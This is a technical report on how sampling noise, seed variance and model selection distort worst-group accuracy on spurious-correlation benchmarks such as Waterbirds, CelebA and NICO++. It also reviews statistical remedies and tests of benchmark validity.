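A worst-group score depends partly on chance. It varies with the sample of test images, the random seed used in training, and the hyperparameter setting that happens to score best on the validation set. The "±" in most results tables covers only the variation between seeds. On the standard datasets, the other two sources of noise can be as large as the gains papers claim.

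### Error from the size of the test group

Suppose a trained model would classify a proportion p of all blond men correctly. Its accuracy on a random sample of n blond men then varies around p with a standard error of

√( p(1 − p) / n )

and about 95% of samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of p. CelebA has 180 blond men in its test set. If p is 88%, the standard error is √(0.88 × 0.12 / 180), or 2.4 points, and the 95% margin is ±4.7 points. Waterbirds has 642 test images of waterbirds over land, so at 87% the margin is ±2.6 points. Both *Mind the GAP* (2024) and *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) give the same counts for these two groups.

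| Dataset | Group | Assumed accuracy | Validation examples | Margin | Test examples | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments (four groups) | Toxic, mentions an identity | 70% | 2,944 | ±1.7 | 8,769 | ±1.0 |
| MultiNLI | Neutral with negation | 78% | 797 | ±2.9 | 1,148 | ±2.4 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds over land | 87% | 133 | ±5.7 | 642 | ±2.6 |
| CelebA | Blond men | 88% | 182 | ±4.7 | 180 | ±4.7 |
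| ISIC 2020 | Malignant, ruler in the image | 65% | 24 | ±19 | 27 | ±18 |

The last row comes from ISIC, a collection of skin lesion photographs. *SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, 2026) used it alongside Waterbirds and the CheXpert chest X-rays. The method adjusts the features of a pretrained image network so that images of the same class lie close together even when their attributes differ. *SpurCon* reports a WGA of 87.1% on Waterbirds, against 84.5% for the best earlier method. The corresponding figures are 73.0% and 71.0% on CheXpert, and 65.0% and 58.6% on ISIC.

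The Waterbirds gain of 2.6 points is the same size as the margin on a single score. The CheXpert test groups have 416 to 844 images, so their margins are roughly 3 to 4 points, larger than the 2-point gain. ProME's leads of 0.2 points on Waterbirds and 2.3 on CelebA are also smaller than the margins in the table.

On ISIC, the smallest group has 27 images, so the gain of 6.4 points corresponds to fewer than two images in that group. But the smallest group is not necessarily the one with the lowest accuracy. The baseline's 58.6% doesn't match any whole number of correct answers out of 27, but it does match 366 correct out of the 625 benign images with a ruler. SpurCon's 65.0% is an average over five seeds, and the worst group may differ between them. For any seed where the worst group was the smallest one, a single image changed worst-group accuracy by 3.7 points.

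These margins apply to single scores, but a gain is the difference between two scores. If the two models were tested on separate samples, the margin for the difference would be about 1.4 times as wide as the margin for one score. When both models are tested on the same images, the margin for the difference is usually narrower than that, because an unusually hard image tends to lower both scores.

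### Variation between training runs

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce models with quite different worst-group accuracy. Papers usually report the standard deviation over a few runs, which readers easily mistake for a margin of error. The 95% margin for the mean of k runs is

t × SD / √k

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and is large when k is small. The margin is about 2.5 times the standard deviation for three runs, 1.2 times for five and 0.7 times for ten.

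In one results table from Yang and colleagues, ERM scores 69.1% on Waterbirds, with a standard deviation of 4.7 over three seeds. This gives the mean a 95% margin of error of almost 12 points either way. Of the 16 other methods in the table, only DFR, at 89.0%, falls outside that range.

More seeds reduce this uncertainty but do not enlarge the test group. Let pᵢ be the probability that a randomly seeded run classifies test image i correctly. The variance in the binomial formula has two parts:

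p(1 − p) = variance of pᵢ across images + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Averaging over many seeds removes the variance between seeds but leaves the variance across images, so a score can be very uncertain even when its standard deviation over seeds is tiny. Suppose every run classifies the same 82% of the blond men correctly and the same 6% incorrectly, and has a 50% chance of being right on each of the rest. Average accuracy is 88%, and the variance across images is 0.076, compared with a total of 0.106. With only 180 blond men, even an unlimited number of seeds would reduce the margin of error only from ±4.7 to ±4.0 points.

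### Why the minimum is too low and the best validation score too high

The errors so far can go in either direction, but taking a minimum biases WGA downward, because it selects whichever group happened to do badly. Suppose a method makes the background irrelevant, so that the model's true accuracy is 87% both on waterbirds over land and on waterbirds over water. Each group has 642 test images and a standard error of 1.3 points. WGA is the lower of the two measured accuracies, which is on average 0.56 standard errors, or about 0.7 points, below 87%. With 16 equally accurate groups of this size, WGA would on average be 1.8 standard errors, or 2.3 points, too low.

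*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) proves that several measures of the gap between groups, such as the largest difference, have a related bias. Noise in the group scores makes these measures too high on average, even if each group's score is unbiased. The paper illustrates the size of the bias with 1,000 simulations per setting.

The bias in the minimum is small when accuracy is far lower on one group than on the others, as it is for blond men under ERM. The bias is largest when accuracy is about equal across groups, which robust training methods aim for. The measured gain of a method that succeeds is therefore slightly too low.

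*Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), a set of image datasets with an adjustable number of groups, shows why this noise matters more when there are more and smaller groups. It proposes scoring the three worst groups instead of only the worst. Selecting SUBG models by this score almost always gave better results in a setting with many groups. Each configuration had 50 runs, with five seeds on each of ten versions of a dataset. The broader score is less noisy, but it can hide a failure confined to one group.

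Model selection produces a bias in the opposite direction. Suppose a search tries 50 settings that are all equally good, with a true accuracy of 88% on blond men. CelebA's validation set has 182 blond men, so each validation score has a standard error of 2.4 points. The highest of 50 independent, normally distributed values is on average 2.25 standard errors above the mean. The winning setting will therefore score about 93.4% in validation, 5.4 points above its true accuracy. On Waterbirds, where the validation group has only 133 images, the inflation is about 6.6 points.

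The expected maximum grows slowly with the number of settings, from 1.8 standard errors above the mean for 16 settings to 3.2 for 1,000. The settings' errors are also correlated, because all the settings are scored on the same images and make many of the same mistakes, and this reduces the inflation. If the correlation is 0.5, the inflation for CelebA falls from 5.4 to 3.8 points.

A separate test set removes this inflation, because the test images played no part in the choice. It can't undo a bad choice, however. Suppose the true accuracies of the 50 settings vary around 85% with a standard deviation τ of 2 points, and the validation scores have a standard error s of 2.4 points. On average:

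| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Validation score of the chosen setting | 85 + 2.25 × √(τ² + s²) | 92.0% |
| True accuracy of the chosen setting | 85 + 2.25 × τ² / √(τ² + s²) | 87.9% |
| True accuracy of the best setting | 85 + 2.25 × τ | 89.5% |

Testing the chosen model on new images lowers its estimated accuracy from 92.0% to 87.9%, and the lower figure is an unbiased estimate. The search also included a model with 89.5% accuracy, which the researcher passed over because of noise in the validation results. A larger test set would measure the chosen model more precisely, but recovering those 1.6 points would require better validation data or a better way of using them.

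### Selection with two validation images per group

An experiment with extremely small groups shows most clearly how severe this noise can be. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five ways of correcting a network that relies on a spurious correlation. ("Clever Hans" was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.) They wanted to imitate medical work, where data are scarce and the validation set is as skewed as the training set.

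| Dataset | Class | Attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Squares (synthetic) | Dark or bright square | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Smiling or not | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Blond or not | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue with or without breast cancer metastases | Hospital, visible as a colour cast |
| Follicles | Primordial or growing ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

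Delzer and Bender made two versions of every dataset except Follicles. In the *symmetric* version, 98% of the images in each class have that class's usual attribute value, so the four groups make up 49%, 1%, 1% and 49% of the data. In the *asymmetric* version, one class is split evenly between the two attribute values and the other is split 98 to 2, which leaves a single minority group with 1% of the data. Each version has 800 training images and 200 validation images, so each minority group has 8 training images and 2 validation images. The test sets are much larger. Follicles has only 1,507 images, and they used it with its natural correlation.

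For each of the nine versions they trained one ResNet-18 with ERM and applied every correction to that same network. Two of the corrections were DFR and group DRO. The other three draw on explainable AI, a field that develops tools for finding out what a model's decisions depend on:

- P-ClArC finds a direction in the network's internal features that tracks the attribute, then removes that component from every image's features.
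- RR-ClArC finds the same kind of direction and fine-tunes the network with a penalty on sensitivity to it.
- CFKD (counterfactual knowledge distillation) generates a slightly altered version of each image that changes the network's prediction. A teacher judges whether the class has really changed. If it hasn't, the altered image joins the training set with its original label, which adds examples to the minority groups.

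All the methods except CFKD need group labels. For the methods that need them, Delzer and Bender selected models by average group accuracy on the validation set, which is the unweighted mean of the four groups' accuracies. The table shows test WGA with true group labels.

| Dataset version | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 88.3 | 53.6 | 37.3 | 50.3 | 4.8 |
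| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 63.0 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 27.6 | 4.8 | 34.1 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 84.4 | 65.4 | 14.3 | 42.7 | 1.5 |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 38.8 | 39.4 | 35.8 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 55.8 | 43.0 | 41.8 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 45.9 | 68.7 | 62.6 | 53.9 | 23.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 36.2 | 54.9 | 65.3 | 75.6 | 60.5 |
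| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 70.8 |
| Mean | 22.3 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 35.8 |

The corrections worked about equally well on symmetric and asymmetric versions. The asymmetric versions usually ended with higher average group accuracy, but they had also started higher.

When a minority group has only two validation images, one image changes that group's accuracy by 50 points and the four-group average by 12.5. Suppose there are two such groups, and a search tries 50 settings that each classify only half of all minority images correctly. Each setting then has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four minority validation images right. If the settings make independent errors, there is a 96% chance that at least one will score 100% on both minority groups.

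Delzer and Bender found several cases where the model that scored highest in validation was not the best on the test set. P-ClArC can remove the attribute at any layer of the network. On the asymmetric version of CelebA Blond, the sixth layer was best on the test set, but the first scored highest in validation. On Follicles, a different way of computing the direction would have raised P-ClArC's average group accuracy on the test set from 76.6% to 81.1%, but it did not score highest in validation. On symmetric Squares, three RR-ClArC settings tied for first in validation, so Delzer and Bender averaged their test results. Validation and test scores followed the same trend on Squares, perhaps because two images represent a group fairly well when the images are so simple.

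They suspect that DFR and group DRO suffered less from this problem because these methods have fewer settings to tune. That agrees with the calculation above, in which trying more settings makes it more likely that one scores well by chance.

### True and automatically found group labels

Delzer and Bender also tested what happens when nobody has labelled the groups. They used SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), which makes a heatmap of the regions that influenced the prediction for each image, then clusters similar heatmaps. Ideally, one cluster contains the images on which the network used the shortcut.

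SpRAy gave usable labels for only five of the nine versions, and usually only after a person had drawn the clusters by hand. The labels were almost perfect on Squares. On symmetric Smiling, SpRAy put 30 images in one of the minority groups, and only 20% of them belonged there. It found nothing usable for either version of CelebA Blond, where the clusters often reflected the background colour instead of gender. (The paper's text lists symmetric Smiling among the failures, but its tables show that the asymmetric version is the one without results.)

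Worse labels generally led to worse models. RR-ClArC's average group accuracy on symmetric Smiling fell from 68.7% with true labels to 57.0% with SpRAy's. But one of the 20 settings with the highest validation scores would have done about as well as the best model with true labels. Training with the faulty labels could still produce a good correction, but the mislabelled validation images kept it from being selected. On Follicles with SpRAy labels, choosing a model by validation score worked about as well as choosing one at random.

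In some results, worse labels gave higher WGA. Group DRO's WGA on symmetric Smiling was 4.8% with true labels and 40.8% with SpRAy's much worse ones, a difference that is hard to explain except by chance.

The Squares results allow a rough estimate of such chance effects. SpRAy's labels there were so accurate that training with them was nearly a repeat of training with the true labels. But between the two runs, RR-ClArC's WGA on the symmetric version rose from 53.6% to 75.2%, and P-ClArC's on the asymmetric version fell from 63.0% to 32.2%. Each test group has 400 images, so the margin of error is at most ±4.9 points. Most of these differences must therefore come from training and selection, which can evidently throw off a single run by 20 or 30 points.

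### How far the result supports explanation-based methods

Delzer and Bender conclude that the explanation-based methods generally outperformed the other two and that CFKD was the most consistent. CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine versions and beat both DFR and group DRO on eight. Chance alone would rarely produce such a one-sided result, even though pairs of versions share a dataset. CFKD's lead over RR-ClArC is much less certain. Their mean WGAs differ by only three points, and CFKD had the highest WGA on four versions, compared with three for RR-ClArC.

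The setup favoured CFKD in some respects. Its teacher, a stand-in for a human expert, was a network trained on data with equal groups, so CFKD had information that the other methods lacked. DFR normally uses held-out data, but here it had to reuse training images, usually only eight per group. In most cases the network already classified all of these correctly, which left almost no error to learn from. Group DRO normally trains a network from scratch, but here it had to repair one that had already fitted the training data. Delzer and Bender say they made these choices to give every method the same starting network and data, and they acknowledge that DFR probably suffered. They did not include simple group balancing with full retraining, such as SUBG or RWG.

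Bender was also first author on the 2023 paper that introduced CFKD, and Delzer and Bender both co-wrote a 2025 follow-up. The study is therefore not an independent test of CFKD. This concern applies less to its evidence about validation, because the failures affected methods of both kinds and appear in the comparison of validation and test scores.

### Tuning on the worst group when data are scarce

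If the worst group's validation score is very noisy, a less relevant but more stable score may lead to a better choice. *Shaky Prepend* (Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan, 2026) tested this in a simulation, using algorithms that predict a numerical value and try to keep the error low in many overlapping groups at once. The data were designed so that lowering the total loss conflicted with lowering the worst group's loss, which should favour tuning on the worst group.

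With 26,000 training points, tuning on worst-group loss lowered that loss. With 260 points, it became unreliable, and for one algorithm, Sleeping Expert, it led to a higher worst-group loss than tuning on total loss. Sleeping Expert makes random choices when it predicts, which adds further noise. Each result is an average over 20 runs. Zhang and colleagues recommend tuning on the metric that matters when there is enough validation data, and on total loss when there is little.

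The case for selecting by validation WGA still holds on the standard benchmarks, where the smallest validation groups have more than a hundred examples and selecting by average accuracy lowered every method's WGA by over ten points. But with only a handful of examples per group, as in Delzer and Bender's data, having group labels does not guarantee a better choice. Nobody has established how small the groups must be before selecting by validation WGA becomes the worse option, and the threshold probably depends on how much the candidate models differ.

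### Remedies and their costs

*Intervals for small groups* cost almost nothing. The simple formula breaks down when a group is tiny or its accuracy is close to 100%. If a model gets two out of two images right, the formula gives 100% ± 0. The Wilson interval avoids this by asking which true accuracies are compatible with the result:

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is the measured accuracy and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For two correct predictions out of two, the Wilson interval is 34% to 100%, and the more cautious exact binomial interval is 16% to 100%. For 158 correct out of 180 blond men, the Wilson interval is 82.2% to 91.8%, close to the simple one. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) provides free software that computes Wilson intervals for subgroup accuracy.

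For other measures, the *bootstrap* resamples the test set with replacement and recomputes the score each time. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of early warning systems, did this 5,000 times for each group and method, including a group of 42. It kept the fitted models fixed and states that its bootstrap intervals therefore leave out the variation from retraining. More papers should state this limitation.

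A confidence interval for one group does not account for searching many groups to find the worst one. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) constructs bounds that hold for all groups at once. It adjusts the correction to each group's size, so most of the extra uncertainty falls on the small groups. A uniform correction would have to be large enough for the smallest group, which would make the bounds for large groups too wide to be useful.

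*Paired tests* compare two models on the same images. Suppose a new model gets 159 of the 180 blond men right and the old one 151, a gain of 4.4 points. If the models had been tested on separate samples, the margin would be ±7.1 points. But suppose the new model alone is right on 12 images and the old model alone on 4. The images on which they agree contribute nothing to the difference, and the margin falls to about ±4.3 points. McNemar's test, an exact version of this comparison, gives the probability that 16 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 4. That probability is 7.7%, so even this gain could be luck.

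For a paired comparison, the researcher needs both models' predictions for every test image, which a score copied from an earlier paper does not provide. If the two models have different worst groups, McNemar's test on one group is not enough. The researcher can instead use the bootstrap, resampling images within each group, recomputing both models' WGAs and taking the difference each time.

*Running more seeds* is simple but takes a lot of compute. If two methods' scores each vary between seeds with standard deviation σ, each method needs roughly 16 × (σ/d)² runs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d. In Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, ERM on CelebA had a standard deviation of 3.7 points. If the other method varied as much, detecting a three-point difference would take about 24 runs of each. With five runs of each, the difference would have to be nearly seven points for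 the same chance of detection.

Using *repeated splits* means dividing the data into training and test sets many times and retraining on each division, so the results reflect both the choice of examples and the randomness of training. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026), a paper on serving groups with different preferences, used 100 splits with 50 seeds each. It took the worst group's score in each run and then averaged those scores, which gives a different result from averaging each group's scores first and then taking the worst. It also subtracted the two methods' scores within each run before averaging, which keeps the comparison paired.

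The splits overlap, so 100 of them contain much less information than 100 independent datasets. The paper therefore used the Nadeau–Bengio correction, which replaces the usual factor 1/J in the variance of a mean over J splits with

1/J + (test examples) / (training examples)

For 100 splits with 80% of the data in training, the factor rises from 0.01 to 0.26, and the margin becomes about five times as wide. The paper used Holm's adjustment for its tests on six separate groups, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on. Repeated splits take more computing time, and their scores no longer match published ones from the official split. In Waterbirds, random splits would also change the task, because the official training and test sets contain the groups in different proportions.

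*Borrowing information across groups* takes fewer resources. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) is designed for data with many tiny groups. In its diabetes example, almost half of the groups have fewer than 25 members. A regression can stabilize the estimates for these groups if similar groups have similar scores. That assumption is risky with spurious correlations, because waterbirds over land may be much harder to classify than the overall results for waterbirds and for land backgrounds would suggest. A regression that smooths over such an exception would hide the failure that WGA is supposed to reveal.

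Some rules for choosing a model penalize variance across runs. Nadir and colleagues compared 15 combinations of weights for their training loss. They took the three with the highest mean WGA on the ISIC validation data and chose the one with the highest mean minus standard deviation. The chosen combination had a mean of 67.5 and a standard deviation of 2.7, and the runner-up had 67.7 and 3.1. This rule favours settings that work reliably, but it requires several runs of every serious candidate. A standard deviation from five runs is uncertain by about a third, so 2.7 and 3.1 are practically indistinguishable. The penalty also does little to address the error from a small validation group, because every candidate is scored on the same few images and has nearly the same sampling error. Reducing that error requires more labelled minority examples in the validation set, and taking them from the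 training set leaves fewer for the model to learn from.

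## Checking that the benchmark and the metric fit the claim

A method can beat its baselines on one dataset by far more than the margin of error and still do badly on another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared the worst-group accuracies that Yang and colleagues had published for 19 methods on different datasets. DFR was best on Waterbirds, with 91.0%. On NICO++, the image collection with 60 classes and six settings, it scored 23.7%, the second-lowest result and almost 14 points below plain ERM.

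This example is more extreme than the general pattern. Across methods, the published scores on Waterbirds and NICO++ have a correlation of −0.15, or +0.18 without DFR, so results on the two datasets are nearly unrelated. The correlation between Waterbirds and CelebA is 0.38, which is still low for two datasets that papers routinely treat as tests of the same ability.

The ranking on NICO++ also seems unstable. WGA there is the minimum over 360 combinations of class and setting, each with at most 50 test images. Several methods scored exactly 40.0% or 33.3% with all three seeds, which suggests that the worst group has only a handful of images. The published scores came from models selected by test WGA. Bell and colleagues reran the methods and selected models by validation WGA instead. Focal loss, which puts less weight on examples that the model already classifies well, then moved from near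 the bottom to first on NICO++. When no method gets any group labels, DFR has the highest score on both datasets. Some, though probably not all, of the disagreement between benchmarks evidently comes from noise or differences in protocol.

### Three tests of a benchmark

Bell and colleagues propose three conditions that a dataset should meet before anyone uses it to rank methods for spurious correlations.

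They call the first one *ERM failure*. An ERM model should be clearly less accurate on some groups than on others, because otherwise there is no worst group to improve. They measure this by the standard deviation of the model's group accuracies. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* makes a related argument about tests on new domains, where ERM often gets the highest accuracy. The paper attributes this to test data that lack the shifts that would make a spurious correlation harmful.

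*Discriminative power* means that different methods get different scores, as measured by the standard deviation of their worst-group accuracies. *Convergent validity* means that benchmarks posing a similar problem should rank methods similarly. Testing it first requires quantifying how similar two benchmarks are.

Mutual information won't do, because it depends only on the labels. If someone replaced every background in Waterbirds with noise, the mutual information would stay the same, although no network could use the backgrounds any more. Bell and colleagues argue that the difficulty also depends on how easily a network learns the attribute and how easily it learns the class. Their statistic K captures this by comparing two trained networks:

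K = log [ P(Y | X, M_RW) / P(Y | X, M_ERM) ]

Here X and Y are the inputs and correct labels of the worst test group. M_ERM is an ordinary ERM model, and M_RW is the same network trained with each example's loss weighted by the inverse of its group's size. P is the probability that a model assigns to the correct labels. K is high when reweighting greatly improves the model on the worst group, and close to zero when it makes no difference.

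As written, the formula covers all the labels in the group together, so K would grow with group size. The published values are so small that they are probably averages per example. If so, a K of 1.32 means that the reweighted model typically gives the correct class 3.7 times the probability that the ERM model does, for example 0.75 instead of 0.20.

K changed as expected when Bell and colleagues altered the data. It rose as they strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds and CelebA. In Waterbirds, adding noise to the backgrounds lowered K, and adding noise to the birds raised it. They also made two datasets as checks. Citybirds has the same birds as Waterbirds, on urban and rural backgrounds, and the same K, 1.32. Animals vs. Plants has photographs from Asia and Europe, with the continent as the attribute. A linear classifier on a pretrained network's features could not identify the continent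 better than chance.

| Benchmark | K | ERM failure (SD over groups) | Discriminative power (SD over methods) | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
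| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

MetaShift has photographs of cats and dogs, and the attribute is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors. ImageNetBG has nine broad object classes and tests whether a classifier depends on the background. The last column shows how quickly a benchmark's agreement with the others falls as their K values move apart, so a higher number is better.

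According to Bell and colleagues, ImageNetBG fails all three tests, while MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail only the last.

### How much weight the tests can bear

The tests have no fixed thresholds. ImageNetBG fails the test of discriminative power with a standard deviation of 2.16, and MetaShift passes with 2.95. MetaShift's worst group appears to have 65 test images, because the published scores are mostly multiples of 1/65 or averages of such multiples. If so, each image accounts for about 1.5 points of worst-group accuracy, and a standard deviation of 2.95 corresponds to about two images.

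Animals vs. Plants meets the first two conditions even though it has no usable correlation between class and attribute. A group can simply be harder than the others, so uneven ERM accuracy is weak evidence that a dataset tests reliance on a shortcut.

The verdict on MultiNLI is also doubtful because it depends on comparing K values from different kinds of network. Bell and colleagues state that such values are not comparable, and they leave CivilComments out of a later experiment for that reason. They use BERT only on MultiNLI and CivilComments, so nearly all the comparisons behind MultiNLI's score for convergent validity must be between BERT and ResNet-50.

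MultiNLI's low K may also reflect a weakness of reweighting. In the 2021 comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, group-balanced sampling beat ERM on this dataset by only two points, while group DRO beat it by more than ten. Bell and colleagues recomputed K with group DRO in place of the reweighted model, and the two versions correlated at 0.97 over all their datasets and modifications, but MultiNLI could still be an exception. They sensibly describe their result as a criticism of how researchers use MultiNLI, which its makers did not design for this purpose.

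Waterbirds and Citybirds share the highest convergent validity, 0.41. They contain the same birds in groups of the same size, so their agreement was almost guaranteed.

K requires group labels and becomes less reliable as errors in those labels increase. Each K value is also specific to one network, and the attribute may be easier or harder for a different pretrained model to learn. Bell and colleagues found that K values stayed highly correlated with the originals (above 0.9) when they changed the learning rate or batch size, though they had to drop two datasets from the batch-size check because training became unstable.

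### Choosing a method by the closest benchmark

If K measures something useful, it should help a practitioner choose a method. Bell and colleagues treated each of eight datasets as a new problem and compared three choices: the method with the best average over all benchmarks, the one with the best average over the valid benchmarks, and the one that did best on the valid benchmark whose K was closest to the new dataset's. One of the eight was Dollar Street, a set of photographs of household objects from different regions of the world.

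| New problem | Best average, all benchmarks (group DRO) | Best average, valid benchmarks (group-balanced sampling) | Winner on the closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.4 |
| CheXpert | 71.8 | 74.2 | 74.0 |
| Citybirds | 89.5 | 88.2 | 88.5 |
| Colored MNIST | 70.8 | 71.0 | 71.1 |
| MetaShift | 75.9 | 80.0 | 72.3 |
| NICO++ | 33.3 | 35.6 | 35.6 |
| Waterbirds | 84.8 | 85.6 | 86.7 |
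| Dollar Street | 58.7 | 58.8 | 59.3 |
| Mean | 71.5 | 72.3 | 71.8 |

The paper reports that picking a method by its results on the closest benchmark gave the best result in five of eight cases. One of the five, NICO++, is a tie, and on Colored MNIST the lead is a tenth of a point. On MetaShift, the rule picked a method that scored 7.7 points less than group-balanced sampling. The means, which the paper does not report, are slightly higher for always using group-balanced sampling than for following the rule. With differences this small, the experiment can't establish that K improves the choice of method. It does agree with the earlier evidence that simple balancing is hard to beat.

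### Gains by kind of shift

A more direct approach is to ask which problem a dataset poses and whether methods make progress on it. Yang and colleagues grouped their 12 datasets by the main kind of shift in each. Without group labels for training or validation, methods consistently improved on ERM for spurious correlations and class imbalance, improved little for attribute imbalance, and did not improve for attributes absent from the training data.

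The table below shows WGA in that setting. The median is over the 16 methods other than ERM and is less sensitive than the maximum to one lucky result. MIMIC-CXR contains chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, with race and gender as the attribute. Living17 covers 17 kinds of living things, and its test images show subclasses that were missing from training.

| Dataset | Kinds of shift | ERM | Median of the others | Highest |
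|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Spurious correlation, attribute imbalance, class imbalance | 69.1 | 74.3 | 89.0 |
| CelebA | Spurious correlation, class imbalance | 57.6 | 66.2 | 74.1 |
| MetaShift | Spurious correlation | 82.1 | 82.6 | 85.1 |
| CheXpert | Attribute imbalance, class imbalance | 41.7 | 71.1 | 75.8 |
| MultiNLI | Attribute imbalance | 66.4 | 64.2 | 66.8 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Attribute imbalance | 68.6 | 67.5 | 68.7 |
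| ImageNetBG | Unseen attributes | 76.8 | 76.8 | 78.2 |
| Living17 | Unseen attributes | 27.7 | 28.0 | 33.1 |
| NICO++ | Attribute imbalance, class imbalance, unseen attributes | 35.0 | 30.9 | 38.0 |

The large gains all come from datasets with unequal classes. MetaShift has a spurious correlation about as strong as CelebA's but nearly equal classes, and the median method gains only half a point on it. In this setting, methods that would normally balance groups balance classes instead, so much of the apparent progress on spurious correlations may be progress on class imbalance. MetaShift alone can't settle this, because its worst group has only 65 images and ERM already does fairly well on the dataset. But results on only Waterbirds and CelebA can't distinguish the two explanations.

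The poor results for attribute imbalance depend on the missing labels. Balancing classes can't help when an attribute is rare. When group labels were available and models were selected by test WGA, group DRO raised WGA from 66.8% to 76.0% on MultiNLI and from 68.9% to 74.4% on MIMIC-CXR.

When an attribute is absent from the training data, reweighting has no examples of it to upweight. The 33.1% on Living17 may be a chance result rather than an exception. Living17's classes are equal in size, so resampling by class should perform the same as ERM, yet class resampling scored 31.4% and ERM 27.7%. That 3.7-point gap gives an idea of how large a chance difference can be.

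Yang and colleagues also trained the network's feature extractor and final classifier separately. Balancing the data only when training the classifier added 8.1 points for spurious correlations and 11.9 for class imbalance, but nothing for attribute imbalance or unseen attributes. Balancing it only when training the feature extractor added 1.1 points for attribute imbalance and nothing for the other three.

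Pretraining on a larger dataset raised WGA more than most methods did. For one vision transformer trained with ERM, WGA on Waterbirds was 51.2% after pretraining on 1.2 million images, 69.9% after 14 million and 82.7% after 3.6 billion. A benchmark that is hard for one pretrained network can therefore be fairly easy for another.

### More classes, more groups and shortcuts learned late

Waterbirds and CelebA each have two classes and four groups, and networks learn their attributes early in training. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) built two datasets to find out what happens when these conditions change.

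SpuCoAnimals has four classes of ImageNet photographs: landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs. The bird classes correlate with land or water backgrounds, and the dog classes with indoor or outdoor ones. Each class has 10,000 training images with its usual background and 500 with the other, which makes eight groups.

SpuCoSun has four classes of scenes (recreational, residential, cultural and infrastructure), and each image has an object pasted into the middle. For example, 98.5% of the recreational scenes contain sports equipment, and 0.5% contain the object associated with each of the other three classes. The four classes and four kinds of object make 16 groups. In the "fast" version, the sports equipment is always a golf ball, which a network learns quickly. In the "slow" version, it can be a golf ball, a basketball or a tennis ball, and the network takes longer to learn the connection.

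They tested ERM and eight methods on these datasets and on Waterbirds, CelebA and UrbanCars, an earlier dataset with two classes and two spurious attributes. They trained more than 5,000 models in total. For each method they tried 16 random settings, then ran the three with the highest validation WGA with three seeds each. The table includes three methods not yet described in this report. Spare clusters the outputs of a network early in training and treats the clusters as groups. EIIL infers groups by looking for a division of the data on which a first model is as inconsistent as possible. PDE starts training on a small group-balanced subset and gradually adds the rest of the data.

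| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | SpuCoAnimals | SpuCoSun, slow | SpuCoSun, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80.1 | 78.7 | 56.8 | 39.0 | 29.3 | 21.9 |
| JTT | 83.1 | 81.5 | 68.3 | 57.4 | 55.8 | 63.5 |
| Spare | 91.6 | 86.5 | 80.5 | 61.6 | 62.2 | 66.3 |
| EIIL | 83.5 | 78.9 | 78.9 | 64.9 | 65.9 | 64.4 |
| DFR | 90.6 | 89.1 | 81.9 | 66.5 | 67.3 | 68.2 |
| Group-balanced sampling | 88.1 | 88.6 | 82.7 | 69.9 | 69.9 | 64.4 |
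| Group DRO | 85.7 | 89.4 | 78.9 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 64.7 |
| PDE | 90.3 | 91.0 | 84.3 | 70.1 | 67.6 | 66.0 |

The most informative comparison is between the two versions of SpuCoSun, which differ only in the pasted objects. Among methods that infer groups, JTT scores 7.7 points lower on the slow version and Spare 4.1 points lower, though EIIL scores slightly higher. Most methods that use group labels also score slightly higher. JTT and Spare both assume that a network relies almost entirely on the shortcut early in training. If the shortcut takes longer to learn, the early network already uses the scene as well, and its mistakes no longer identify the minority groups. Joshi and colleagues confirmed that the inferred groups were less accurate. A paper that claims its method infers groups on its own should therefore include a test with a shortcut that networks learn late.

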